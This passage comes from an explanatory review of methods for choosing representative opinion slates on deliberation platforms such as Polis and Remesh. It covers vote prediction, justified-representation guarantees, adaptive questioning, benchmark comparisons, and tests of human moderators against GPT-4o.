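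Real predictions are much less accurate than this. Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75% to 80% for Remesh. Larger groups have more room for error, but a model that predicts people's votes from those of similar participants tends to repeatedly mispredict the votes of the same kind of person, such as someone who disagrees with their usual allies on one subject.

Lequeu and colleagues tested several kinds of prediction model, including STUMP, on 14 datasets from Polis, Remesh and Make.org. They trained the models on 70% of the votes, tuned them on 15% and tested them on the remaining 15%. The most accurate model, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and statements, ranked only fifth at preserving approval rates and sixth at preserving the views of groups. STUMP was slightly less accurate but distorted the results much less, and was the best compromise overall.

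However, no model did well. For each statement, the researchers calculated the range of approval rates that was plausible given the votes cast. The approval rate in a good model's completed matrix should fall within that range for about 95% of statements, but no model reached 95% on any dataset. The test assumes that people who voted on a statement are typical of those who didn't. This is doubtful if keen participants cast most of the votes, but that is unlikely to explain every failure.

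For each statement, they also looked at the group whose approval rate the predictions changed most. Even with the best model, that rate changed by an average of 21.7 percentage points. An error of that size could easily make a statement wrongly appear to be bridging, or hide one that is. Some of the change must be due to chance, though. In the session on the right to assemble, only about 1,130 votes were kept for testing, less than one per statement, so the researchers had very few real votes from any group to compare with the predictions.

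People who vote little are probably most at risk from inaccurate predictions. When Lequeu and colleagues gave the models fewer votes per participant, the predictions became less accurate and distorted the groups more. In Gelauff's Polis data, a quarter of participants cast no more than six votes in their first session. The models also performed worse in some languages than in others in a Make.org consultation held in 22 languages.

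### Why fixed questions fail

Halpern and colleagues doubt that predicted votes could support a guarantee like JR's. They instead choose which statements to show each participant so that the real votes are enough.

The simplest scheme fixes all the questions before anyone votes, as Remesh does with random sampling. Its advantage is that no participant can influence what another sees. But Halpern and colleagues show that it can require an impractical number of questions.

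The argument for a slate of two uses three statements. Half the participants approve only statement 1, and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. JR requires statement 1 to be on the slate because half the population approves it and nothing else. To make the task easier, suppose each question covers two statements and the whole population answers it.

All three statements have 50% approval, so the mediator can't tell from the totals which is the odd one out. Finding out requires a question that pairs two of the three. Without one, the mediator has to guess which two to select, with a one-in-three chance of leaving out statement 1.

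The 197 statements form 19,306 possible pairs. If a fixed scheme covers fewer than one in 18 of them, it has at most a 1/6 chance of including any of the three useful pairs. The chance of a lucky guess is 2/3, so the scheme succeeds at most 5/6 of the time. An adaptive scheme, which uses earlier answers to choose later questions, needs only about a hundred questions. It can find the three statements with any support by covering every statement in 99 questions, then compare those three in at most three more.

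The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements, *m*. With longer slates, the number of questions needed can grow faster. For a slate of six, Halpern and colleagues construct seven statements that look identical in every pair and differ only when the same people vote on three at once, so the number of questions grows with *m*³. For long enough slates, a computer search found cases in which it grows at least as fast as *m*¹¹, so doubling the number of statements multiplies the number of questions by at least about 2,000.

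These are worst cases, designed to be as confusing as possible, and real opinions are more orderly. The result means that a fixed scheme can't guarantee JR in every discussion, but it may still produce a good slate in most.

### Choosing questions as votes arrive

Halpern and colleagues adapt the local search for proportional approval voting, which raises a slate's points by swapping statements. If the platform could put each question to everyone, the procedure would be:

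1. Start with any slate of *k* statements.
2. Ask about the whole slate together with a batch of other statements, and repeat until the batches have covered every statement.
3. Find the unselected statement that would gain the most points if added. If it would gain less than *n*/*k* points, stop.
4. Otherwise add it, remove the statement whose loss costs the fewest points, and return to step 2.

The test in step 3 can certify a slate, however the mediator found it. If no unselected statement would gain *n*/*k* points, the slate satisfies extended JR, which gives larger groups a claim to more places. In the twelve-person example, *n*/*k* is 4. The best addition to a1, a2, b1 is x, which would gain 2.33 points, so the slate passes. Adding b1 to a1, a2, a3 would gain 4 points, so that slate fails the test.

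A slate can miss the certificate and still be fair. Suppose there are four participants and two places. Participants 1 and 2 approve p, participants 3 and 4 approve q, and all four approve r. The slate p, q represents everyone and satisfies extended JR. But adding r would gain half a point from each person, for a total of 2 points. This equals *n*/*k*, so the slate misses the certificate.

In practice, participants arrive one at a time and answer only for themselves. The "noisy" version of the procedure therefore shows each batch to many people and estimates the gains from their answers. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of participants it needs is at most:

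578 × *H*ₖ × ⌈(*m* − *k*)/(*t* − *k*)⌉ × (α*k*² / ((1 − α)*k* + 1))³ × ln(4*mk*⁴/δ)

Here *t* is the number of statements each participant votes on, *H*ₖ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The value of α sets how strict the guarantee is. It is full extended JR at α = 1, while at α = 0.5 a group must be twice the usual size before the guarantee applies to it.

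For the discussion about Uber, take *m* = 197, *k* = 5, *t* = 20, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Each participant sees the five selected statements and 15 others, so 13 batches cover all 197 statements. The formula gives 578 × 2.28 × 13 × 45.6 × 16.1, or about 12.6 million participants. That is more than 6,000 times the number who took part, and the guarantee would still cover only groups with at least 40% of the participants. Full extended JR would need 4.3 billion participants.

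The formula gives a number of people that is always sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. Much of the excess arises because the procedure discards all its votes after every swap and shows unpromising statements as often as promising ones. Halpern and colleagues therefore designed a second adaptive method that keeps old votes, shows promising statements more often, and makes a swap as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

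### Tests on Polis and Reddit

The researchers tested these methods on 13 Polis datasets, each with 87 to 1,000 voters and 31 to 1,719 statements. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements, which was 65% of the total in the dataset with the fewest statements and 1% in the dataset with the most. The researchers selected slates of five, seven and ten statements from each dataset, making 39 selection problems, and ran each problem ten times.

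| Method | Votes available | Cases in which the slate missed the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Local search | All | 0% |
| Improved adaptive method | 20 per participant | 17% |
| Most-approved rule | All | 38% |
| Simple noisy method | 20 per participant | 66% |

The improved method met the certificate in 83% of cases with a few hundred voters rather than millions. Its misses were small, and in every case the guarantee still held for groups a third larger than the normal threshold. The most-approved rule did worse even though it had every vote, so on this measure the choice of rule mattered more than the missing data. The simple method did worst, which shows how much it matters to use the votes efficiently.

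A slate can miss the certificate and still satisfy extended JR, so the most-approved rule may have violated extended JR less than 38% of the time. Halpern and colleagues removed every statement that more than 60% of participants approved, because such statements make proportionality trivial. The remaining problems were therefore harder than the ones mediators usually face. They also needed a complete matrix to simulate the questions, so they used software to predict the missing votes and treated the predictions as real votes. Predicted votes probably follow neater patterns than real ones, which may have helped the adaptive method.

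An experiment with Reddit votes shows more clearly how the most-approved rule can leave some voters with little representation. The researchers combined votes from two opposed forums, r/politics and r/Conservative, which gave them 608 voters and 2,135 comments, and selected ten comments. Under the most-approved rule, about 60% of voters approved seven or more of the ten, while about 25% approved one at most. When local search selected the comments using all the votes, fewer than 10% of voters approved one at most. The adaptive method produced a distribution similar to that of local search, although each voter had judged less than 1% of the comments. Its selection narrowly missed the certificate.

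### Coverage with missing or mistaken votes

Lindeboom and colleagues find the same contrast between fixed and adaptive questions for maximum coverage, which aims to give as many participants as possible at least one statement they approve. The number of votes needed to come close to the greedy algorithm's guarantee of 63% of the maximum grows at least as fast as *m*² with fixed questions, but only slightly faster than *m* with adaptive ones.

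For each place on the slate, the adaptive version of the greedy algorithm shows random participants the statements already selected and a batch of new ones. It uses their answers to estimate how many more people each of the new statements would cover.

The guarantee again requires many votes. For 1,000 statements, a slate of eight and 20 votes at a time, Lindeboom and colleagues calculate that 432,920 votes are enough to reach 85% of the usual guarantee, with a 5% chance of failure. That figure appears to be missing a digit. Their algorithm's settings give 83 batches, 326 people per batch, 20 votes per person and eight rounds, which is 4,329,280 votes. Asking every participant about every statement would therefore take fewer votes in any discussion with fewer than about 4,300 participants, not 430 as the paper implies. A second algorithm, the swapping method that allows for quotas, needs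 nearly a trillion votes.

In tests on 18 Polis datasets and 100 artificial ones, both algorithms reached 85% to 95% of the coverage they achieved with every vote when each participant answered between one and five sets of 20 questions. The theory behind the second algorithm would require far more votes, about 700 million sets per participant for the discussion about Uber.

It isn't clear that this is good enough to justify the method. Losing 5% to 15% of the coverage could cancel the better algorithm's 6.3% advantage over the most-approved rule, which was measured with every vote available. The most-approved rule would also lose some coverage if votes were missing, but Lindeboom and colleagues didn't test it that way.

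They also consider mistaken votes, since people who answer many questions get tired or careless. When they reversed each vote with a probability of 10%, coverage fell by only 3% to 5%, even though the errors created more false approvals than there were true ones left. This is because participants approved only about 9% of the statements in the Polis data as they had prepared it. With both missing and mistaken votes, coverage fell to between 70% and 80% of the full-information level when each person answered one set of questions, and rose to between 85% and 95% when each person answered five.

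The 9% approval rate is a reason for caution, because the median participant in Gelauff's 119 conversations agreed with about 61% of the statements they voted on. Routing favours statements that people agree with, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the way the researchers filled in the missing votes probably affected their results. The errors in their tests were also independent of one another, and independent errors tend to cancel out. A prediction model's errors often go in the same direction for everyone in a group, so these tests don't show that a slate would withstand such errors.

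### Late statements and early voters

Both sets of guarantees assume that all the statements exist before the questions begin. On a real platform, new statements keep arriving, and people who have already left can't vote on them unless they return. Only about 8.5% of the participants in Gelauff's data came back for a second session. A statement submitted on the last day may therefore get too few votes for any method to assess it, however popular it would have been.

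Halpern and colleagues suggest setting a deadline for new statements, as Polis has sometimes done, and letting voting continue afterwards. Polis's routing also helps by favoring new statements. A statement with no votes has about ten times the weight of one with 20 votes split evenly between agreement and disagreement. Neither measure brings back the early participants. If a campaign group's members all vote on the first day and the general public comes later, a late statement's approval rate reflects only the public's votes.

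Adaptive questions also give early voters more influence, because their answers help decide what later participants see. This may affect what those participants think and write. It can also distort the data, because a promising statement that the first few voters happen to reject may then be shown too rarely for its score to recover. The improved method of Halpern and colleagues reduces this risk by calculating upper and lower limits for each statement's value that stay wide while votes are few. Polis's formula allows for this uncertainty only through a bonus for new statements, which fades quickly.

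Halpern and colleagues propose that an adaptive method could choose some of the statements each participant sees, or all of the statements for some participants, while the platform's existing system chooses the rest. A mediator could choose some of the remaining statements purely at random. Random selection would be less efficient, but it would provide approval rates that early voters hadn't influenced and real votes for checking any predictions.

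## What comparisons of the methods found

Most tests of selection methods compare one new rule with the rule that picks the most-approved opinions, and few compare several kinds of method. Grossi (2026) writes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that there is virtually no research on which algorithms deliberation platforms should use, and that the study of representative slates has stayed almost entirely academic.

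Hafid and colleagues scored seven methods on votes from past discussions. In a trial reported in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) asked people how well three kinds of summary represented their concerns.

### Seven methods, six questions

Hafid and colleagues used the same Remesh sessions, on protest and the right to assemble, that Revel and colleagues had used to test GreedyCC. Both papers depend on the same few hundred Americans, so agreement between them is only weak confirmation.

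They first measured how hard each question was by selecting five statements at random. They called a question "controversial" if this left more than 20% of participants unrepresented, and "consensual" if it left fewer than 5%. Only two questions were controversial. One asked how people's experience of protests had influenced their view of the right to assemble (105 participants and 105 statements), and the other asked what makes a protest appropriate (307 participants and 306 statements). The four consensual questions had between 201 and 306 participants. They excluded questions between the two thresholds, which probably explains why this benchmark has six questions while Revel and colleagues had ten.

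The seven methods were:

- random selection, repeated 100 times
- the most-approved rule
- the bridging rule that uses the lowest approval rate in any political group
- a greedy diversity rule, which keeps adding the statement that most reduces the coverage gap
- justified representation (JR), using GreedyCC
- balanced justified representation (BJR)
- DiverseBJR, the researchers' own method.

The last three fill a place at random whenever no statement has enough supporters to qualify. The political groups were based on how participants rated themselves on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

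Each slate received five scores. The first three are the unrepresented share, the coverage gap and redundancy. The fourth is the median unrepresented share across the political groups. The fifth, called consensus, is calculated by finding each selected statement's lowest approval rate in any group and taking the highest of these rates.

The table below shows the two new measures for the twelve-person example, with groups A, B and C in place of the political groups.

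| Slate | Unrepresented share | Median across groups | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| a1, a2, b1 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| a1, a2, x | 25% | 50% | 17% |
| a1, b1, x | 8% | 0% | 17% |
| a1, b1, c1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even here, no slate is best on everything. Only a1, b1, c1 represents everyone, and only the slates with x have any consensus.

The median can hide groups that a slate leaves unrepresented. For the slate a1, a2, b1, the median is 0%, although nobody in group C approves anything on it. With five political groups, two could be entirely unrepresented without raising the median above zero. Hafid and colleagues chose the median so that one badly served group couldn't dominate the score, but an organiser would want to know about such a group.

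### No method was best at everything

The next table summarises the results for small slates on the controversial questions, except where it mentions another size.

| Method | Unrepresented share | Coverage gap | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-approved rule | About the same as random selection, or worse | Usually the largest | High |
| Bridging rule | Better than most-approved, usually worse than the JR family | Smaller than most-approved | High |
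| Greedy diversity | Can beat JR and BJR on medium-sized slates | Usually the smallest | Lowest |
| JR and BJR | Large improvement with very few statements | Smaller than most-approved | Fairly low |
| DiverseBJR | Usually the best with two or three statements | Smaller than most-approved | Second lowest |

The most useful finding for a mediator is that the most-approved rule performed poorly. Popular statements often have the same supporters, so the second and third statements chosen represent few additional people. Randomly chosen statements are less popular, but they are less likely to appeal to the same people.

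Bridging slates necessarily had the highest consensus because their first statement is the one that scores highest on that measure. JR slates, BJR slates, and DiverseBJR slates of two or more statements scored about as well on consensus as most-approved slates. Protecting large groups therefore didn't stop a slate from including a broadly acceptable statement. But a single statement determines a slate's consensus score, so the others could still be divisive.

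Bridging was a reasonable compromise overall, but the mediator has to ask participants about their politics, and the result depends on how well their answers capture the real divisions.

All the methods represented more people on the consensual questions, and the bridging and diversity rules improved the most. The choice of method makes little difference to representation on these questions, since five random statements represent more than 95% of participants. On longer slates for the same questions, BJR and DiverseBJR generally had larger coverage gaps than JR and bridging.

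A mediator using BJR or DiverseBJR who wants to add a statement to the slate may also have to replace some of the others, a drawback the scores don't measure. Changing the slate's length changes every statement's quota, so a slate of four may not contain all three statements from the slate of three. The most-approved and bridging rules keep the existing statements and add the next one on the list.

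Speed is unlikely to determine which method to choose. The diversity rule and DiverseBJR take the longest to prepare because they compare every pair of statements. For a discussion as large as Bowling Green's, with 3,940 statements and 7,890 participants, this takes at most about 120 billion elementary comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle.

### Slates of one or two statements

Hafid and colleagues recommend DiverseBJR for slates of about one to five statements, but their published algorithm gives reason to doubt that recommendation for the shortest slates.

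When only one statement is selected, the threshold *n*/*k* is the whole population, so JR, BJR and DiverseBJR all pick at random unless everyone approves the same statement. No other method can leave out fewer people than the most-approved rule, because a single statement leaves out exactly the people who don't approve it.

With two places, the first goes to the most-approved statement if at least half the participants approve it. Another statement wins the second place by votes only if everyone in the remaining half approves it. That requires every participant to approve at least one of the two statements, which is unlikely on a controversial question. Otherwise, the second place is filled at random. If no statement has the approval of half the participants, both places are normally filled at random.

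JR, BJR and DiverseBJR are therefore almost the same procedure for a slate of two. Any advantage for DiverseBJR at that size must come from how it breaks ties for first place or from luck in the random choice. Hafid and colleagues report 100 runs of purely random selection, but not how many times they repeated the random choices within the other methods.

In the reported experiments, DiverseBJR did better than BJR at every value of ε tried, where ε is the distance below which two statements count as near-duplicates. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because a single unlucky run of BJR could produce the same pattern if every comparison used that run. Averaging many runs of both methods would show whether DiverseBJR is better on average.

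### What the benchmark doesn't test

The aim was to include, for each measure, a method that optimises it. Bridging optimises consensus, and the diversity rule reduces the coverage gap step by step, so their success on those measures was expected. Each method's results on the measures it doesn't target are more informative.

However, no method in the benchmark directly targets the unrepresented share. The greedy coverage algorithm would, because it continues to choose by coverage when GreedyCC starts filling places at random. It would probably leave out fewer people than any of the seven methods, except on the shortest slates. Lindeboom and colleagues compared greedy coverage with the most-approved rule on Polis data, but nobody has tested it alongside bridging, BJR and DiverseBJR.

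The random filling also affects the comparison on longer slates. When Revel and colleagues selected eight statements, GreedyCC satisfied JR with at most two of them. On a slate of that size in this benchmark, about six statements would be random. This may be why the diversity rule, which selects no statements at random, can overtake JR.

None of the five scores measures proportionality, so a slate can give two people as many places as six and still score perfectly on representation. Hafid and colleagues conclude that DiverseBJR offers the strongest trade-off between proportional representation and diversity, but they don't report how often its slates satisfied BJR. They also don't define a combined score, so "strongest trade-off" is a judgement about several curves. An organiser who cares most about consensus could choose bridging from the same results.

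Other limits are common to this kind of research. Remesh's software predicted nearly all the votes. The discussions were already over, so no participant saw any of the new slates. Both controversial questions were about protest in the United States. On the question with 105 participants, each person changes the unrepresented share by almost one percentage point, so a small difference between two methods could result from a few predicted votes.

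### A check with complete votes

To find out whether the predictions had affected the results, Hafid and colleagues repeated the comparison on data from a virtual citizens' assembly in Britain. The data came from the study of the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that drafts statements for a group to agree on. About 200 people discussed nine policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In small groups, each person wrote an opinion and rated the others' on a seven-point scale.

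The researchers counted "somewhat agree" or stronger as approval and everything else, including "neutral", as non-approval. They kept the 174 groups with exactly five members. They left out the bridging rule and the two measures that need political labels because the public data doesn't include participants' politics.

JR, BJR and DiverseBJR again quickly reduced the unrepresented share, and BJR and DiverseBJR had smaller coverage gaps and less redundancy than the most-approved rule. This is evidence that the first findings weren't just a product of Remesh's predictions.

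This is weak evidence about real deliberations, though. Five statements allow only ten slates of two, and Hafid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs an algorithm to summarise five opinions. The 174 groups also aren't independent tests, because about 200 people fill their 870 places and the average person appears in more than four groups.

The most-approved rule represented the most people when the slate had one statement. This result is guaranteed, because the statement with the most approvals leaves out the fewest people, although Hafid and colleagues call it unexpected.

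### Why the language model was left out

Hafid and colleagues also tried gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it the question and the full list of statements, but no votes, and asked it to copy out *k* statements that were collectively representative. They prompted it to treat each statement as both a voter and a candidate, and to estimate from similarities in meaning which voters would approve which candidates.

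The model occasionally returned too few statements, especially when asked for ten to twenty, and on the British data it sometimes returned two when asked for one. Slates that are too short tend to have less redundancy and represent fewer people, so their scores aren't comparable with those of full slates. Other prompts didn't solve the problem, and the researchers left the model out of the main results. In the one comparison they published, it did worse than most methods at most slate sizes, but they warn against relying on that result.

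The test is weak evidence about language models in 2026. GPT-4.1-mini was a small model when OpenAI released it in April 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced it. A mediator's software could also easily detect an answer with the wrong number of items and ask again. And because the other methods had the votes and the model didn't, the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results came from the model's judgement and how much from its lack of information.

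### Choosing viewpoints instead of statements

Venkat's trial, described in an MIT master's thesis, included a type of method that the benchmark doesn't cover. This type uses abstract argumentation, a branch of logic that studies which arguments a person can accept together.

Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, describe a method of this kind. They object that the statements Polis uses to represent a group may contradict one another. Their method therefore selects whole viewpoints, each a consistent set of statements, in four steps:

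1. Someone records which statements "attack" which others, meaning that the two conflict and a person can't accept both.
2. Software finds every set of statements that contains no attacks between its members and counters every attack from outside. It keeps the sets that can't grow any further without breaking these conditions. These are the viewpoints.
3. Each participant gets a score for each viewpoint, equal to the share of the statements they approved that appear in it.
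4. A voting rule selects *k* viewpoints, counting only the best score that each participant gets from any of them.

Bernreiter and colleagues illustrate this with eight statements from a Polis discussion of electoral reform in Canada. Some statements supported the existing first-past-the-post system, and others supported one of several more proportional systems. The researchers added the attacks between statements by hand and found eight viewpoints.

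When selecting two opinions, the rule that maximises the average score reached an average of 93.8%, but at least one participant scored zero. A rule that maximises the lowest score reached an average of 93.6%, and every participant scored at least 50%. Protecting the worst-off participants therefore lowered the average by only 0.2 percentage points in this case.

The method's main weakness is its first step, because whoever decides which statements conflict also decides which viewpoints the method can consider. One viewpoint selected by the first rule combines the claims that first-past-the-post brings more stable government and that proportional representation will reduce partisanship. These claims don't formally conflict, and someone could believe both, but a minister might struggle to recognise the combination as a political position.

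In a discussion with thousands of statements, nobody could check every pair for conflicts by hand. Bernreiter and colleagues suggest asking participants to identify the conflicts or using software to extract them, but they acknowledge that the software still had serious problems in 2024. Their larger tests used 2,750 artificial discussions to measure how well the rules work once the conflicts are known. These tests did not examine whether people find the resulting summaries useful.

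### Asking people whether they feel represented

In a randomised controlled trial with a nationally representative sample, Venkat measured how well participants felt three kinds of summary represented their concerns. The first came from Polis's clustering. The second came from an algorithm inspired by computational social choice, the field that produced JR, and was meant to portray every perspective. The third came from an argumentation algorithm and was meant to keep each perspective consistent.

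The social-choice method consistently did better than Polis's clustering, which suggests that people notice the difference between the methods. A rule can satisfy a desirable mathematical condition without making anyone feel better represented, and the benchmark could not have detected such a case. Venkat also concludes that the social-choice approach needs more theoretical work before it is fully suited to real deliberations.

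The result supports using social choice theory more than it supports any particular rule within it, since JR, BJR, proportional approval voting and maximum coverage can select different slates from the same votes. The trial also compared whole summaries, and Polis organises its summary around opinion groups, so people may have been reacting to that arrangement as well as to the choice of statements.

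Polis is also a less stable point of comparison than it seems. It starts each calculation of opinion groups from the previous result, so the groups can depend on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 Polis conversations. The new number matched the one Polis had reported in 70 conversations, was higher in 33, and was lower in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated groups are better, but a second Polis summary of the same votes might have contained different statements and done better or worse in the trial.

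### How to judge a selection method

Vote-based measures are fast and repeatable. A researcher can score thousands of slates in an afternoon, try every size from one to twenty, and identify which participants each slate leaves out. A survey can't do this because each new slate needs new respondents.

These measures treat any approval as representation, so someone who approves "Passengers should be safe" counts as fully represented even if they really wanted a ban on Uber. The measures also can't detect when a slate misses a point nobody wrote down, or when people approved a statement because it was vague.

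People's own judgements can reveal these problems but have weaknesses too. Respondents who see only a summary don't know what it omits. An average rating can be high while a minority feels ignored, just as a high total of approvals can come from one side. People may also rate a summary highly because it is clearly written or pleasantly laid out.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that language models' ratings of opinion summaries agree only weakly with people's. The study collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions and had 4,500 people judge summaries of them. The weak agreement suggests caution about asking a language model to play the part of the respondents, although doing so would be cheaper.

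An organiser choosing a method would do best to start by comparing methods on the votes from one of their own past discussions. Random selection, the most-approved rule and greedy coverage make good baselines, because a complicated method that can't beat them isn't worth using. The results should include the worst-served group as well as the average, and the unrepresented share should be calculated from actual votes wherever possible.

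The organiser could then show the two or three best slates, with the same layout and length, to randomly chosen participants. The organiser could ask for a rating and for what is missing, then compare the answers with each person's votes. If people who approve one statement on the slate feel no better represented than people who approve none, the unrepresented share is a poor guide. A measure that counts several approvals per person, as proportional approval voting does, may be better.

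## Human moderators and language models as selectors

The tests above compare algorithms with one another. An organiser considering adopting one also needs to know how it compares with the human moderators who select opinions now.

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of the public discusses an issue in groups of about ten. The groups propose questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator picks between 5 and 15 to put to the panel. The study used 12 past online sessions run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Eight were about reforming American elections, and four were about AI chatbots and AI agents, with participants from eight countries. Participants submitted between 48 and 293 questions per session.

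### The JR value

Nobody had voted on all these questions, so De and colleagues couldn't use an approval matrix. They use a version of justified representation (JR) for graded preferences instead. Each participant *i* has a score *u*ᵢ(*q*) for every question *q*. Their score for a slate is their score for the question on it that they like best:

*v*ᵢ(*W*) = the maximum of *u*ᵢ(*q*) over all questions *q* in *W*

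JR fails if some submitted question *q* and some group *G* of at least *n*/*k* participants satisfy:

the minimum of *u*ᵢ(*q*) over *G* > the maximum of *v*ᵢ(*W*) over *G*

In other words, the lowest score any member of the group gives *q* is higher than the highest score any member gives anything on the slate. If every score is 0 or 1, this is the same as the ordinary definition.

The JR value, α, is the size of the largest group with such an objection, divided by *n*/*k*. A slate satisfies JR if its value is below 1, and lower is better. In the twelve-person example, *n*/*k* is 4. The slate a1, a2, a3 leaves the four supporters of b1 with an objection, so its value is 1 and it fails. The value is 0.5 for a1, a2, b1; 0.25 for a1, b1, x; and 0 for a1, b1, c1. Unlike the pass-or-fail test, the JR value can rank slates that all satisfy JR.

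The auditing algorithm finds the largest objecting group as follows:

1. Pick a submitted question, and use one participant's score for the slate as a threshold.
2. Count the people who score the question above the threshold and the slate at or below it.
3. Repeat for every participant's slate score and every submitted question, and keep the largest count.

Suppose three people score a question at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the slate at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. All three prefer the question to anything on the slate, but they can't object together because the first person's score for the slate is higher than the other two people's scores for the question. The largest objecting group therefore has only two members, so the JR value can leave out some discontent.

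De and colleagues also give a faster version that sorts the scores and goes through them once. The slower version needs only about 25 million comparisons for the largest session, so the extra speed matters mainly when scoring many slates.

### Estimating preferences from wording

The scores are estimates. Software turns each question into an embedding, and a participant's score for a question is the similarity between that question's embedding and the embedding of the question the participant submitted. De and colleagues chose this method partly because a moderator can explain it to participants.

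The audit counts each submitted question as one voter, so a small group that submitted two questions counts twice, and someone whose idea the group dropped doesn't count at all. It measures how well a slate represents the submitted questions, which is not quite the same as how well it represents the participants.

The researchers checked the similarity scores on pairs of questions from Quora that people had labelled as having the same meaning or not. A matching pair scored higher than a non-matching one about 87% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can recognise the same question in different words, but it doesn't show that someone would be satisfied with a question that is merely similar to their own.

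### How the moderators did

The researchers compared the moderators' slates with random slates and an optimised slate. An integer program chose the optimised slate from the submitted questions to minimise the JR value. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write *k* new questions summarising the submitted ones. They did this 100 times per session, with the questions in a different order each time.

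| Source of the slate | Range of JR values | Average over the sessions | Sessions with a value below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, average of 100 | 1.08 to 1.46 | 1.25 | 0 of 12 |
| Moderator | 0.74 to 2.23 | 1.10 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 0.82 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0.44 | 12 of 12 |
| Optimised choice | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.37 | 12 of 12 |

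The moderators failed JR in half the sessions, and in three they did worse than the random average. Three of the six failures had values between 1.02 and 1.05, and in each the slate would have passed if the objecting group had contained one fewer question. The other three had values of 1.27, 1.68 and 2.23. In the worst session, a moderator had to choose 11 of 293 questions. An objecting group needed only 27 questions, and about 60 formed one.

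The audit may be slightly unfair to the moderators. In five sessions, including two of the three worst, they put sets of very similar questions to the panel together. The panel heard every question in a set, but the audit counted only one at a time and averaged the results. This probably made little difference because the questions were so alike.

De and colleagues' claim that slates from language models "consistently outperform" the existing human process holds for the best of 100 slates, which beat the moderator's in every session. But GPT-4o's average slate was worse than the moderator's in two sessions, narrowly in one (0.75 against 0.74) and clearly in the other (1.05 against 0.83). A moderator who asks the model once will get something like the average slate. Choosing the best of 100 requires the audit, which accounts for the whole improvement from 0.82 to 0.44.

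In the eight smaller sessions, the best GPT-4o slate and the optimised slate did about equally well. In the four sessions with more than 150 questions, the optimised slate was much better, with values of 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.40 to 0.56 for the best GPT-4o slate. However, finding the optimised slate may take too long during a live event, whereas a model can write new questions while the panel waits.

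### Is a lower value a better slate?

The optimised slate necessarily has the lowest value of any slate of submitted questions, because the program minimises the number the audit reports. A fairer test is to score it with different embeddings. De and colleagues did this with three embedding models, and every optimised slate still passed, though the values often rose a lot. In one session, the slate scored 0.27 with the embeddings used to choose it and 0.79 with another model's. The passes therefore seem fairly reliable, but the exact values depend heavily on the choice of embeddings.

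All three models also measure text similarity, which is not the same as agreement. "Why is ranked-choice voting fairer?" and "Why is ranked-choice voting unfair?" have the same subject and almost the same words, so the models would probably rate them as similar, although they come from opposite sides. This may do little harm when the slate consists of questions, since one good answer from an expert could satisfy both people. It would be a serious error with statements of opinion, so an organiser who has votes shouldn't replace them with text similarity.

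Moderators may also have had other aims. In the first session on elections, the moderator's slate had a JR value of 0.84 and the optimised slate 0.42. Both satisfied JR, with the largest objecting group containing six of the 57 questions for the moderator's slate and three for the optimised one. The optimised slate included a question about how to change the system to benefit all Americans, which no expert could answer well in a few minutes. The moderator instead chose a question about how soon any reform could take effect. A moderator may prefer questions that are clear, that earlier speakers haven't already answered, or that give both sides a fair hearing, and the JR value doesn't measure these qualities. Since the sessions were over, nobody could ask participants whether they would have noticed the difference between the slates.

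The results are good evidence for auditing a moderator's draft but weaker evidence for replacing the moderator. De and colleagues have added the audit to Stanford's platform. It shows the JR value of each draft slate and how similar each selected question is to every submitted one. A moderator can then tell participants whose questions each selected question represents.

### Writing the slate instead of choosing it

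GPT-4o's slates consisted of new text, which can in principle represent people better than any selection of existing statements. For example, a quarter of the participants might endorse a sentence that no participant wrote. *Generative Social Choice*, the work that introduced balanced justified representation (BJR), therefore treats every possible statement as a candidate.

The method uses a language model to predict how highly a participant would rate any statement, based on what that person has written, and to write statements that suit a given group. It builds the slate as the greedy procedure for BJR does, adding one statement at a time and setting aside *n*/*k* people for each. Here the model writes every statement, aiming to make the lowest rating within some group of *n*/*k* remaining participants as high as possible.

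Fish and colleagues prove that if the model did both tasks perfectly, the slate would satisfy BJR against every statement anyone could write, including ones nobody submitted.

The model would have to read everyone's opinions at once, which isn't possible in a large discussion. If it can read the opinions of only an eighth of the participants at a time, the number of requests needed for a guarantee can grow exponentially with the number of participants. This worst case requires a very odd population, where almost any small group has a favourite statement that nobody else likes. If opinions follow simpler patterns, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on how many people take part. The sample size grows with about the fourth power of *k*, the length of the slate, so doubling *k* requires samples roughly 16 times as large.

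For a pilot in August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about abortion and to rate how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). GPT-4o's predictions of ratings it hadn't seen were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 87% of the time. It was much worse at identifying which participants could agree with one another, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find the groups and used GPT-4o only to write statements for them.

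A second sample of 100 people rated the resulting slate of five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a comparison slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the participants' answers. This six-person difference could easily be due to chance.

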